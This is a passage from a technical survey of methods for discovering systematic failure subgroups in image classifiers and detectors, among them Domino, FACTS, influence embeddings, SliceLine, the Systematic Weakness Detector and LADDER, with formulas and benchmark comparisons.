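To find patterns in errors without clustering, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a second, very simple classifier for each class. This classifier predicts from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original model will get the image right. It can only draw a flat boundary between right and wrong, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary points from easy images to hard ones. If the errors have nothing in common, no flat boundary will separate them well from the correct predictions, so the simple classifier's accuracy on new images measures how consistent the failure is.

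Captions can also have a position along this direction. Jain and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They chose the specific captions whose difference from the general one pointed most strongly towards the hard or the easy side.

One test of the method used a model that judges age and a version of CelebA with a strengthened correlation between age and gender, so that old men and young women were overrepresented. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. Another test made one kind of object rare within each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare kind ranked first in 80% of the classes, although the only candidates were the five kinds in each class.

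Chest X-rays gave a less clear result. The class studied was patients without effusion (fluid around the lungs). Some were X-rayed from front to back, which does not require the patient to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of all images in the class, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged, so they were only slightly more common among the flagged images than among the errors. The result also does not establish that position caused the errors, because front-to-back X-rays tend to be less clear and to come from sicker patients.

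A single direction per class can describe only one failure. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this limit using photographs of six classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting. Each class was tied to one context, which left five subgroups per class that broke the pattern. Failure directions scored a precision at 10 of 0.19, where the highest possible score was 0.20 because one discovered subgroup cannot fully match five known ones. The method found images that broke the pattern almost without error, but it could not sort them by subgroup.

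### Making the shortcut stronger first

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, first trains a new network to rely more heavily on shortcuts. An ordinary network can learn a shortcut and also memorise the exceptions, which makes the exceptions harder to pick out. FACTS therefore puts a heavy penalty on large weights, which keeps the network too simple to memorise much. It tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one for which confidence in the correct label varies most within a class. Wide variation is useful because a network that relies on a shortcut should have high confidence on images that fit the shortcut and low confidence on the exceptions.

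On the version of the dataset with a 95% correlation, an ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two kinds of image, while the penalised network's differed by 23 points. FACTS then fits a separate mixture for each class, much as Domino does, but uses the penalised network's scores for all classes instead of the prediction alone.

FACTS had a precision of 0.62 on this dataset, compared with 0.27 for Domino. The full scores explain much of the advantage. Yenamandra and colleagues got 0.58 with the scores alone, but only 0.38 with CLIP embeddings, whether or not they added the bare prediction. FACTS and Domino tied on Waterbirds (1.0) and CelebA (0.9), which have only one or two subgroups to find.

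Precision at 10 makes any method that returns many subgroups look better than it is, because it doesn't penalize subgroups that match no known one. FACTS returned 36 subgroups per class. Ranking them by accuracy put the relevant ones near the top, but the best matches recovered only about a third of the known subgroups' members, compared with 15% for Domino. FACTS also looks only for correlations and assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. It trains its own, deliberately biased network, so a developer still has to check that the model in use fails on the same images.

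### Errors with the same origin

Images can look alike and still fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore asked that the errors in a subgroup be wrong for the same reason. They took the reason for a prediction to be the training images behind it, and estimated the influence of a training image *z′* on a test image *z* with a known formula:

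$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Each gradient ∇*L* describes how small changes in the network's weights would change the loss on one image, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The result approximates how much the loss on *z* would change if the model were retrained without *z′*. Two test images count as similar if the training images affect their losses in similar ways. Comparing influences across an entire training set would be slow, so the method compresses each test image's influences into an embedding (100 numbers in most of the experiments) and clusters the embeddings.

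If only the network's last layer counts, the similarity between two images can be written out (leaving aside the correction by *H*):

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \;\cdot\; x^{\top}x'$$

Here *y* is the true label, *p* is the predicted probabilities, and *x* is the model's own embedding. Images fall in the same group when the model makes the same kind of mistake on them and represents them similarly. Domino is designed to strike a similar balance, but its user has to choose the weight γ.

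The method can also list a subgroup's "opponents", the training images that raise its loss most. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group in a bone-age dataset, but not to the test images. In each case, the worst subgroup consisted of test images from that age group. Class labels alone would have revealed which age group was failing, but about 80% of the opponents carried the added tag, stripe or blur, which points to the cause. On ImageNet, the method put vine snakes and analogue clocks in one failing subgroup. Its opponents all contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes.

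On the benchmark's photographs, influence embeddings scored 0.65 for rare subgroups, 0.55 for correlations and 0.67 for wrong labels, against 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 for Domino. On a smaller benchmark of artificial images, influence embeddings found 91% of the planted failures, compared with 79% for Spotlight and 64% for Domino, but their false discovery rate was 15%, about double Domino's 7%. Domino had beaten Spotlight on the larger benchmark, so such rankings evidently depend on the test.

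### Connected neighbours instead of tight clusters

The mixtures in Domino and FACTS assume that a subgroup forms a compact cloud. But images that share a property may lie along a curve, with each one close to a few others and the two ends far apart. Yu and colleagues allow for this by linking every image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. They define the manifold compactness of a subgroup as its average number of internal links:

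$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,\,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

where *q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. Their search method, MCSD, gives each image a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,\,j} w_i\, w_j\, q_{ij}$$

while keeping the total weight below a set share of the images. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards links, with λ setting the balance. The images with the largest weights form the subgroup.

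A comparison on CelebA supports using manifold compactness instead of variance, a usual measure of spread, to judge how alike a subgroup's members are. Blond men should be more alike than blond people in general, but their embeddings had a higher variance (39.6 against 36.2). Manifold compactness, by contrast, rose whenever Yu and colleagues narrowed a subgroup by gender or hair colour.

They also tested MCSD on 886 settings from Domino's benchmark, covering faces and ImageNet photographs. The scores are precision at 10.

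| Method | Correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot reduces the model's embeddings to two dimensions, then clusters them together with the model's confidence. MCSD had the highest manifold compactness, but this is weak evidence that it works better, since MCSD is designed to maximise compactness. It is unknown whether MCSD beats influence embeddings, because nobody compared them directly. Comparing their published results is also unreliable, because Domino's scores differ by up to 13 points between the two papers.

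MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it works for object detectors as well as classifiers. Yu and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv7 on BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and ran MCSD separately for pedestrians and traffic lights. AP for pedestrians was 53.8 on the discovered subgroup, compared with 71.4 overall. For traffic lights, it was 57.3 on the subgroup and 69.2 overall. The sampled images from both subgroups were all taken at night, while a sample of high-loss images showed no common pattern. Spotlight found a set with a lower AP for traffic lights, 46.3, but its images were less alike. MCSD thus found a condition that any developer would have listed without it, and the experiment doesn't show whether darkness or something else about the night scenes caused the misses.

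### Grouping only the errors

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026), the most recent of these methods, returns to collecting all the errors and adds a way to sort them. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates the probability of each concept on a named list, such as "medium size" or "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those probabilities alone. A wrong answer must therefore come either from a wrongly recognised concept or from the way the model combines the concepts.

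CB-SLICE uses only the images that the model misclassifies. For these images, it switches each concept on and off, measures how much the predicted class probabilities change, and keeps the concepts with the most effect. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted values. To explain a cluster, it changes the concepts again and picks those that most affect whether an image belongs to that cluster.

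Konforti and colleagues compared the method with others on four datasets with known failing subgroups: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors) and MNIST-Sum (pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up). On CelebA the model had to recognise gender, not hair colour. The table shows the results for Domino, run on the same concept bottleneck models. Purity is the share of all images in a discovered subgroup that belong to the known one.

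| Dataset | Domino, precision at 10 | CB-SLICE, precision at 10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Much of the gain in purity probably comes from discarding the images that the model classified correctly. In the Waterbirds training set, 184 landbirds appear on water and 3,498 on land. The model classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, which would leave about 37 errors. If it also misclassified 1% of the landbirds on land, that would add 35 more. Landbirds on water would then make up 5% of all landbirds but about half of the misclassified ones, before any clustering. No rival method in the comparison was run on the errors alone, so it is unclear how much the concepts contribute.

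Their best argument for concepts comes from Waterbirds. Most landbirds on water were classified correctly, so the background could not fully explain the failures. In one failing subgroup, the model misjudged landbirds as medium-sized. About 94% of birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% among those that also have a lake in the background. Body size therefore contributes to failures in the standard example of a background shortcut, which the usual four subgroups do not show.

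The method still needs labels, because a concept bottleneck model is trained on concept annotations. In these tests, the annotations included the background in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA, so the cause was already among the labelled concepts before the search began. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when concepts are missing or wrongly annotated. The explanation also describes the concept bottleneck model's failures, and a different network trained on the same images may fail for other reasons.

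Their results also show how much the validation set matters. Domino's precision on Waterbirds was 1.0 in Yenamandra and colleagues' test but 0.53 in theirs for an ordinary network. This is probably because the standard validation set has no correlation between bird and background, so it contains many failing images, while Konforti and colleagues drew theirs from the training data, where such images are rare, as they would be in practice. No method can find a failure that is absent from the validation set, as Wang and colleagues note about their own method.

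### What the embedding leaves out

Clustering can only find properties that affect the embedding. A model's own embeddings have an advantage because they must differ between subgroups of a class if the model's accuracy differs between them. Sohoni and colleagues show that a larger accuracy gap makes the subgroups easier to separate.

The advantage holds only within a class. d'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight, which searches all classes together, could miss the problem in Waterbirds. If a network represents little besides the background, its representations of waterbirds on land lie among those of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 3,554 training birds on land are waterbirds, so even if the network got every one of them wrong, the error rate for the whole region would be 1.6%. This may be why Spotlight's precision on Waterbirds was at most 0.05 in Konforti and colleagues' tests.

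CLIP's embeddings offer no such guarantee, since the model under test does not use them, and two subgroups with very different accuracy may overlap completely in CLIP's space. General embeddings have still worked better on average than the model's own. In tests of trained models on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP and BiT both beat the model's own embeddings by nearly 15 points of precision. CLIP's lead was much smaller for correlations, which a model has to represent if it relies on them. On chest X-rays with simulated errors, embeddings trained on X-rays and their written reports scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for BiT. Eyuboglu and colleagues also ask whether embeddings learned from the web might overlook failures on groups of people who are underrepresented there.

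In driving scenes, night changes almost every pixel of an image, while a small pedestrian covers only a few. An embedding of the whole scene probably reflects the darkness far more strongly than the pedestrian's size, so a search through such embeddings could return "night" even if the model missed the pedestrians because they were small. To test whether size was the cause, someone has to measure each pedestrian and treat size as a named attribute.

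## How can named attributes be searched for failing combinations?

A developer can describe every image or object by a fixed list of attributes and search their combinations for high error rates. For example, once a table lists the size of every pedestrian, the developer can check by counting whether a detector misses small ones more often. Every subgroup found this way has a description from the start, such as "at night and partly hidden", whereas a developer who clusters images must then work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

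### The number of combinations

Nine attributes with two values each define 9 × 2 = 18 subgroups when taken one at a time. There are 36 ways to pick two of the nine, and each pair has four combinations of values, so pairs add 144 subgroups and bring the total to 162. In general, *m* attributes with *v* values each give

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\, v^i$$

subgroups defined by at most *k* attributes. For nine two-valued attributes, that is 834 subgroups with up to three attributes and 19,682 with up to nine. For 72 two-valued attributes, the three-attribute combinations alone number 477,120.

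Most of these subgroups contain few images or none, and adding a condition can never make a subgroup larger. If only eight images show a pedestrian at night in the rain, at most eight show a pedestrian behind a van in those conditions. A method that requires at least ten images per subgroup can therefore skip the van subgroup, and any narrower one, without checking the data. Error rates, however, can rise or fall as conditions are added.

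### From broad subgroups to narrow ones

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, developed SliceFinder for tables such as census records. It tests all subgroups defined by one condition, then those defined by two, and so on. To count as problematic, a subgroup *S* must have a large enough effect size, which compares its average loss *L<sub>S</sub>* with the average loss *L<sub>R</sub>* on the rest of the data:

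$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{L_S - L_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_R^2}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages differ by about one standard deviation, and most of the experiments required at least 0.4. The difference must also be unlikely to be due to chance, which SliceFinder checks with Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{L_S - L_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_R^2/|R|}}$$

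Unlike the effect size, *t* grows with the number of examples. With many tests, some subgroups will still pass by luck, so SliceFinder also limits the expected share of false alarms.

Once SliceFinder finds a problematic subgroup, it does not test narrower subgroups within it. This keeps the results short and easy to read, but it can miss the worst subgroup. Chung and colleagues ran SliceFinder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest problematic subgroup was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. The model also had an unusually high loss on people with doctorates, but SliceFinder would not test married people with doctorates because it had already reported married people. Similarly, if it reported small pedestrians, it would not test small pedestrians in fog.

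The next two subgroups on the list were husbands and wives, who together number 13,869 and must be almost the same people as the married subgroup. A list of failing subgroups can therefore be much longer than the number of separate problems.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. Its subgroups cannot overlap, so an early split limits what it can find later. On the census data, it split off married people, and one of the next subgroups it found contained seven people and was defined by four conditions. To compare the methods, the researchers flipped half the labels in randomly chosen subgroups. The broad-to-narrow search recovered these subgroups more accurately than the tree, and both did better than ordinary clustering. On the real data, the clusters' average effect size was close to zero. However, the clustering used only the features,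 whereas methods such as Domino also use the model's errors.

### A score for error and size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise SliceFinder's rule for hiding subgroups with large errors. Their own method gives every subgroup a score and returns the *K* highest:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here *ē<sub>S</sub>* is the average error in the subgroup, *ē* is the average error in all the data, and the subgroup contains |*S*| of the *n* examples. The first term raises the score for a high error rate, the second lowers it for a small subgroup, and α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores 0, and only subgroups that score above 0 count.

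With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, a subgroup with 10% of the data and three times the average error scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A subgroup with 1% of the data and five times the average error scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15, so SliceLine would not return it. At 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting, no subgroup can score above zero, because a subgroup cannot account for more than 100% of the total error.

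SliceLine also ignores subgroups with less than 1% of the data by default. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so it would skip them. The defaults suit a developer who wants to find where most of the errors are, but someone looking for the worst subgroup, however small, has to lower the minimum size and raise α.

Using the score lets SliceLine skip more subgroups than using size alone. A narrow subgroup can't have more members or more total error than any of the broader ones that contain it. SliceLine uses these two limits to calculate the highest score the narrow subgroup could reach. If that score is no higher than zero, or no higher than the *K*-th best score found so far, SliceLine skips the subgroup and all narrower subgroups within it. It is still guaranteed to find the true top *K* among subgroups defined by up to as many attributes as the user allows.

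SliceLine searched combinations of up to six attributes in one day of online advertising data, which had 192 million rows and about 76 million attribute values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to matter, and the search took under 45 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

### Thousands of failing subgroups

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) applies a similar search to images. A language model that can also read images proposes the attributes and labels every image. The search drops subgroups with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only by joining surviving ones that differ in a single attribute. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking every combination. The method then removes any subgroup on which the vision model does better than on a broader subgroup containing it, because the extra attribute doesn't help explain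 the failures. Labelling the images usually takes more than 95% of the total time.

Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups, each defined by three attributes, on which a model's performance was at least 0.2 below its overall level. For four detectors of cars and pedestrians, they found between 2,014 and 4,808 such subgroups in 2,481 images from KITTI. Many of these subgroups must overlap heavily, and some with only ten or so images will score that badly by chance.

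A further experiment tested whether overlapping subgroups share a fault. A classifier of bear species and teddy bears got only half of the white, sitting teddy bears right. After further training on 20 such images, it got 87.5% right. Its accuracy on failing subgroups that shared one of the two attributes also rose, from 84.0% to 86.2%, while its accuracy on those that shared neither fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. The gain on related subgroups is small and comes from a single trial, but it is consistent with those subgroups partly sharing a fault.

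The detectors tended to fail on the same subgroups. Their worst 10% of subgroups overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that detection failures come mostly from the difficulty of the task, and classification failures more from the training data. The inference is reasonable, since the detectors agreed even though only one of the four had trained on KITTI images.

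### What wrong attribute labels do

A few wrong attribute labels hardly change a subgroup's average performance, as Chen and colleagues argue, but only if the attribute is common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people wear hats, and that a program labels all 50 correctly but also labels 5% of the bareheaded people as wearing hats. About 98 people then have the hat label, and nearly half of them are bareheaded. If a model fails only on people in hats, its error rate in the labelled subgroup will be about half the true rate. The worst subgroups are often rare, so wrong labels can cause the search to miss them.

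The Systematic Weakness Detector, introduced in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025), tries to correct for this. It starts from a list of attributes based on the operational design domain. CLIP then assigns the values by comparing each image with a description of each value. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-Data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) had already examined this use of CLIP. According to the 2025 paper, it worked very well on portraits but less well on pedestrians, who may be in odd poses, in poor light or partly hidden.

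To measure how often CLIP is wrong, people check 60 randomly chosen samples for each attribute value. The check gives two numbers. The precision *p* is the share of those labelled as having the attribute who really have it, and *q* is the share of those labelled as lacking it who really lack it. The error rates observed in the two labelled subgroups are then mixtures of the true rates:

$$o_{\text{in}} = p\, e_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\, e_{\text{without}}$$

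$$o_{\text{out}} = (1-q)\, e_{\text{with}} + q\, e_{\text{without}}$$

Here *o* stands for an observed error rate, inside or outside the labelled subgroup, and *e* for the true rate with or without the attribute. Solving the two equations gives the true error rate for the attribute:

$$e_{\text{with}} = \frac{q\, o_{\text{in}} - (1-p)\, o_{\text{out}}}{p + q - 1}$$

Suppose the observed error is 30% inside the labelled subgroup and 5% outside it, and that 50% of the images labelled as inside and 98% of those labelled as outside are labelled correctly. The true subgroup's error is then (0.98 × 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.05) / 0.48, or 56%, and the error on all other images is about 4%. The observed error was only 30% because half the images in the labelled subgroup belonged to the low-error majority.

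The correction also increases uncertainty. It divides the gap between the two observed rates by *p* + *q* − 1, so in this example it turns 25 points into 52. With 60 samples checked, a precision of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, which alone moves the corrected error between about 50% and 63%. If *p* + *q* is close to 1, the attribute is about equally common in both labelled subgroups, so the labels contain almost no information and the detector discards the result.

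The formula also assumes that the tested model's errors do not depend on whether CLIP's label is right. This may be wrong, because images that CLIP mislabels may also be harder for the tested model. In the example, suppose the model fails on 20% of the people falsely labelled as having the attribute, instead of 4%. The observed error rate of 30% then implies an error rate of 40%, not 56%, on the correctly labelled people. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this dependence does occur, and they give a complete formula that includes terms for it. The detector leaves those terms out because measuring them for every subgroup would take too much human work.

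The detector runs SliceLine, limited to combinations of two attributes, once with the observed errors and once with the corrected ones, then merges the two lists. It calculates the precisions for pairs of attributes from those of the single attributes instead of having people check each pair.

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried this on an artificial table with 200,000 rows, nine two-valued attributes and errors planted in chosen subgroups. About 30 of the 162 possible subgroups were failing. When the labels had a precision above 80%, the search found the same subgroups with or without the correction. When the labels were poor, the uncorrected search found only a few of the failing subgroups, while the merged list included most of them, along with some false ones. The test was favourable because they built the table without the correlations between attributes that real images always have.

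### People in hats

CelebA allowed a more realistic test, because people have already labelled its images. A classifier trained on a large version of ImageNet had to recognise each of the 202,599 portraits as a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. Many of its wrong answers were "artifact", meaning a man-made object, or "pompadour", a hairstyle. Neither answer is absurd, because a portrait can also show other things, such as a hat.

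The list had nine attributes, including gender, age, beard, glasses and hat. All seven of the detector's top subgroups involved hats.

| Subgroup | Observed error with CLIP's labels | Corrected error | Error with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, woman | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
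| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

CLIP's labels understated all of these failures. For example, CLIP labelled 7,393 people as women in hats, while the human labels give only 2,947. The correction brought the error rate closer to the truth in five of the seven subgroups, but it overshot in six and made the estimate for unsmiling people in hats worse. The correction is more reliable for finding subgroups than for estimating their error rates. The seven include the six worst according to the human labels, although not in the right order. Without the correction, the top result was pale people in hats. CLIP recognises pale skin poorly, and the detector discarded this subgroup because its labels were too unreliable.

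Most of the seven repeat the same finding, since almost everyone in a hat is also labelled "not bald". Gender does seem to matter, though. The error rate was 69% for women in hats and 44% for the 9,795 people in hats labelled "not bald". If that group includes nearly everyone in a hat, the error rate for men in hats must be about a third. A search of single attributes would have found hats but not this difference between women and men.

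### Comparison with clustering

On the same model, Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three methods that need no attribute list: Domino, Spotlight and the failure directions of Jain and colleagues. They measured how much each method's top subgroup overlapped with the five subgroups that were worst according to the human labels. The overlap is the number of images in both subgroups divided by the number in either.

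| Method | Images in top subgroup | Error in top subgroup | Overlap with each of the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 |
| Failure direction | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 |

Domino's top subgroup contained 64% of the model's failures, and captions such as "a photo of the vocalist person" did little to explain them. Spotlight provides no captions. The failure direction was captioned "a photo of a person wearing a hat", which was correct but omitted gender. When the researchers looked at samples from each subgroup, they struggled to say what distinguished it.

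The low overlaps are weaker evidence against these methods than they appear, because the five reference subgroups came from the same nine attributes that the Systematic Weakness Detector searches. A method that found a different, real failure would score badly. Spotlight's subgroup had a 92% error rate, compared with 69% for the worst reference subgroup. Its images probably share something outside the nine attributes, but nobody has identified it. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that such methods can find new weaknesses and suggest that, with better descriptions, these methods could complement a search of named attributes.

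### Pedestrians, with the small ones removed

The researchers then tested three models on pedestrians: a detector on BDD100K, a segmentation network on Cityscapes street scenes, and an industrial partner's railway-scene network on RailSem19. They cut each pedestrian out of the image so that CLIP would label the person and not the background.

Before searching, the researchers removed pedestrians who covered few pixels, mainly because size affects performance so strongly that it would have dominated every finding and hidden weaker effects. In addition, neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge the age or gender of someone a few pixels high. Small pedestrians are also usually farther away, so the researchers considered them less urgent for braking.

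Small size is a known cause of failure, so excluding small pedestrians is a sensible way to look for other causes, but the results then apply only to larger pedestrians. Hüger treats the small ones as highly relevant because safe driving often depends on recognising distant people early.

| Dataset | Average error | Worst subgroup found | Its corrected error | Largest of the top five subgroups | Its corrected error |
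|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% | Not blurry | 12.6% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark-skinned adults | 10.5% | Dark skin | 5.9% |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% | Young | 86.6% |

All of the top five subgroups on BDD100K included "not blurry", even though a detector should do better on people who appear sharp. Poor labels are the likely explanation. When people checked CLIP's labels for pedestrians, they agreed with 71% of the "blurry" labels but only 48% of the "not blurry" ones. The correction therefore divided the observed gap by 0.71 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.19, which turns a gap of 2 points into one of more than 10. The two other attributes in these subgroups are more believable. People were harder to detect when partly hidden, which the dataset's own labels record, and when wearing dark clothes.

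On Cityscapes, all five subgroups included dark skin, but only 55% of CLIP's "dark skin" labels were right. The corrected figures also contradict each other, because based on the listed sizes, the 690 dark-skinned adults would account for about 72 errors, more than the 59 for all 997 dark-skinned pedestrians. On RailSem19, the 100% error rate for young people with dark skin, a subgroup of 173, seems to be capped. The paper lists a gap of 46 points between this subgroup and the average, which would put its error rate at 110%.

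These results are good reasons to investigate age, skin colour and clothing further, but they do not measure how much each one matters. A careful follow-up would begin by labelling the few hundred pedestrians in each subgroup by hand.

### What the list leaves out

A search can return only the attributes on its list. In the CelebA test, people in hats accounted for only about 4,300 of the model's 11,300 failures. The model also labelled many portraits as "pompadour", but the list had no attribute for hairstyle other than baldness, so even a perfect search with perfect labels could not have returned that hairstyle.

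Some easily named attributes are hard to label. Hüger, for example, had to drop pedestrians at crosswalks from his list of dangerous conditions because his image measurements could not detect crosswalks reliably. Lists of attributes can also miss relations between objects, such as a child standing between two parked cars. *GH-ESD* (2025), which proposes a method for finding failures on individual objects, argues that such lists capture these relations poorly and that the number of combinations grows very quickly in complex scenes.

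The test images may also lack a combination even though each of its attributes is on the list. HiBug2 can guess at such cases by taking a failing subgroup and replacing one attribute value with a similar one. One KITTI detector's performance was 64.6% lower on these predicted subgroups than overall. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) instead generates images from written descriptions of subgroups, so it can test a classifier on subgroups too rare to appear in a dataset. Gannamaneni and colleagues caution that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the result. Someone must also decide which attributes to describe.

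When the real cause is not on the list of attributes, the search may return one that correlates with it. The list for pedestrians covered gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion and size, but not lighting. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that BDD100K has many night scenes and that Cityscapes images are rather grey, which may be why dark clothes and dark skin came up so often. If the detector misses people because they are poorly lit, and CLIP tends to label poorly lit people as darkly dressed, the search will return dark clothing.

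## Can language models propose what the failing images have in common?

A search over named attributes works only if someone thinks of the right attribute first. Language models can help by proposing attributes. HiBug2, for example, uses a language model to write the list of attributes to search. Other methods also give the language model descriptions of the images, so that its proposals reflect the data, and then check each proposal against the vision model's errors.

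### Proposing and checking

The full loop has four steps. A captioning model describes the images, unless text such as medical reports already exists. A language model reads the descriptions and suggests properties the failures may share, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". Another model scores every image on each property. Finally, a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. This test is essential because a language model can produce a plausible list of shared properties for almost any set of images, including a random one.

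*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes Bias-to-Text, an early method that takes keywords from captions of misclassified images rather than asking a language model to propose them. It then scores each keyword with CLIP. A keyword scores high if it is closer in CLIP's embedding space to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. On Waterbirds, "bamboo" scores high because many misclassified waterbirds have bamboo behind them. However, a single keyword cannot express how two objects relate.

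AdaVision, the tool in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), relies on a human tester to decide which topics to pursue. It suggests topics, finds images for each one and picks out those on which the vision model probably fails.

### LADDER: from errors to sentences

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, look for what the correctly classified images of a class have and the misclassified ones lack. Their method first learns a linear map π from the classifier's own embedding Φ(*x*) to CLIP's embedding of the same image. It then subtracts one average from the other:

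$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{correct}} \pi(\Phi(x)) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{wrong}} \pi(\Phi(x))$$

LADDER searches a collection of sentences and retrieves the 200 whose embeddings best match Δ, or 100 for medical images. For waterbirds, these include captions about ducks and seagulls on the ocean. For chest X-rays, the sentences come from radiology reports in a separate dataset, so the X-rays under test don't need reports of their own.

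GPT-4o reads the sentences without seeing any images and proposes attributes. Its instructions name the task, such as classifying bird species, but leave out words like "water", "background" and "tube" that would reveal the answer. GPT-4o also writes five test sentences for each attribute. LADDER averages the embeddings of these sentences and measures how close each image is to the average. It reports the attribute if the images that lack it have an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the whole class.

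On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the classifier was correct for about 98% of the images that LADDER labeled as showing a chest tube and 31% of the others. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier was missing most of the patients who had not yet been treated. On Waterbirds, LADDER linked the classifier's accuracy to flight as well as to lakes and boats. Accuracy was 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for the rest. The effect of flight is less certain because LADDER compares images with whole sentences. If the test sentences for flight also mention the sea, part of the gap comes from the background.

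LADDER can use any information that can be written down. Ghosh and colleagues converted the records that accompany mammograms into text, and GPT-4o proposed that errors might depend on the patient's age and on the file's brightness convention, which determines whether low pixel values appear white or black. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and other patients, and by 10 points between the two conventions.

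The method's results depend on the quality of its text. For mammograms, the sentences came from templates filled with a fixed list of findings, such as masses and calcifications, so they worked much like a list of attributes. Ghosh and colleagues report higher precision for LADDER than for Domino and FACTS, especially on medical images. This advantage is doubtful on Waterbirds, because a comparison in *GH-ESD* lists a precision at 10 of 0.86 for LADDER and 1.0 for each of the other two.

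### GH-ESD: one object at a time

If a detector misses one of ten cars in a street scene, labelling the whole image as a failure mixes the missed car with nine successes. GH-ESD, which researchers at Apple published in December 2025, therefore examines each object separately and compares the failures with correctly detected objects. It uses the annotators' box for a missed object and the detector's box for a false detection. It can also handle badly drawn outlines and, where needed, whole images.

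The proposals come from two sources. First, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives a description of the task and lists situations in which the detector might miss the object, confuse it with another class or report it where there is none. Second, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, describes regions from a sample of the images. The language model then extracts recurring properties from these descriptions and rewrites them as phrases. A phrase can include details that the attribute "partly hidden" leaves out, such as what is hiding a bicycle.

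To score an object, GH-ESD gives a vision-language model the image, the coordinates of the box and the phrase, and asks whether they match. The model computes a number *z* for each possible next word, and GH-ESD turns the numbers for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

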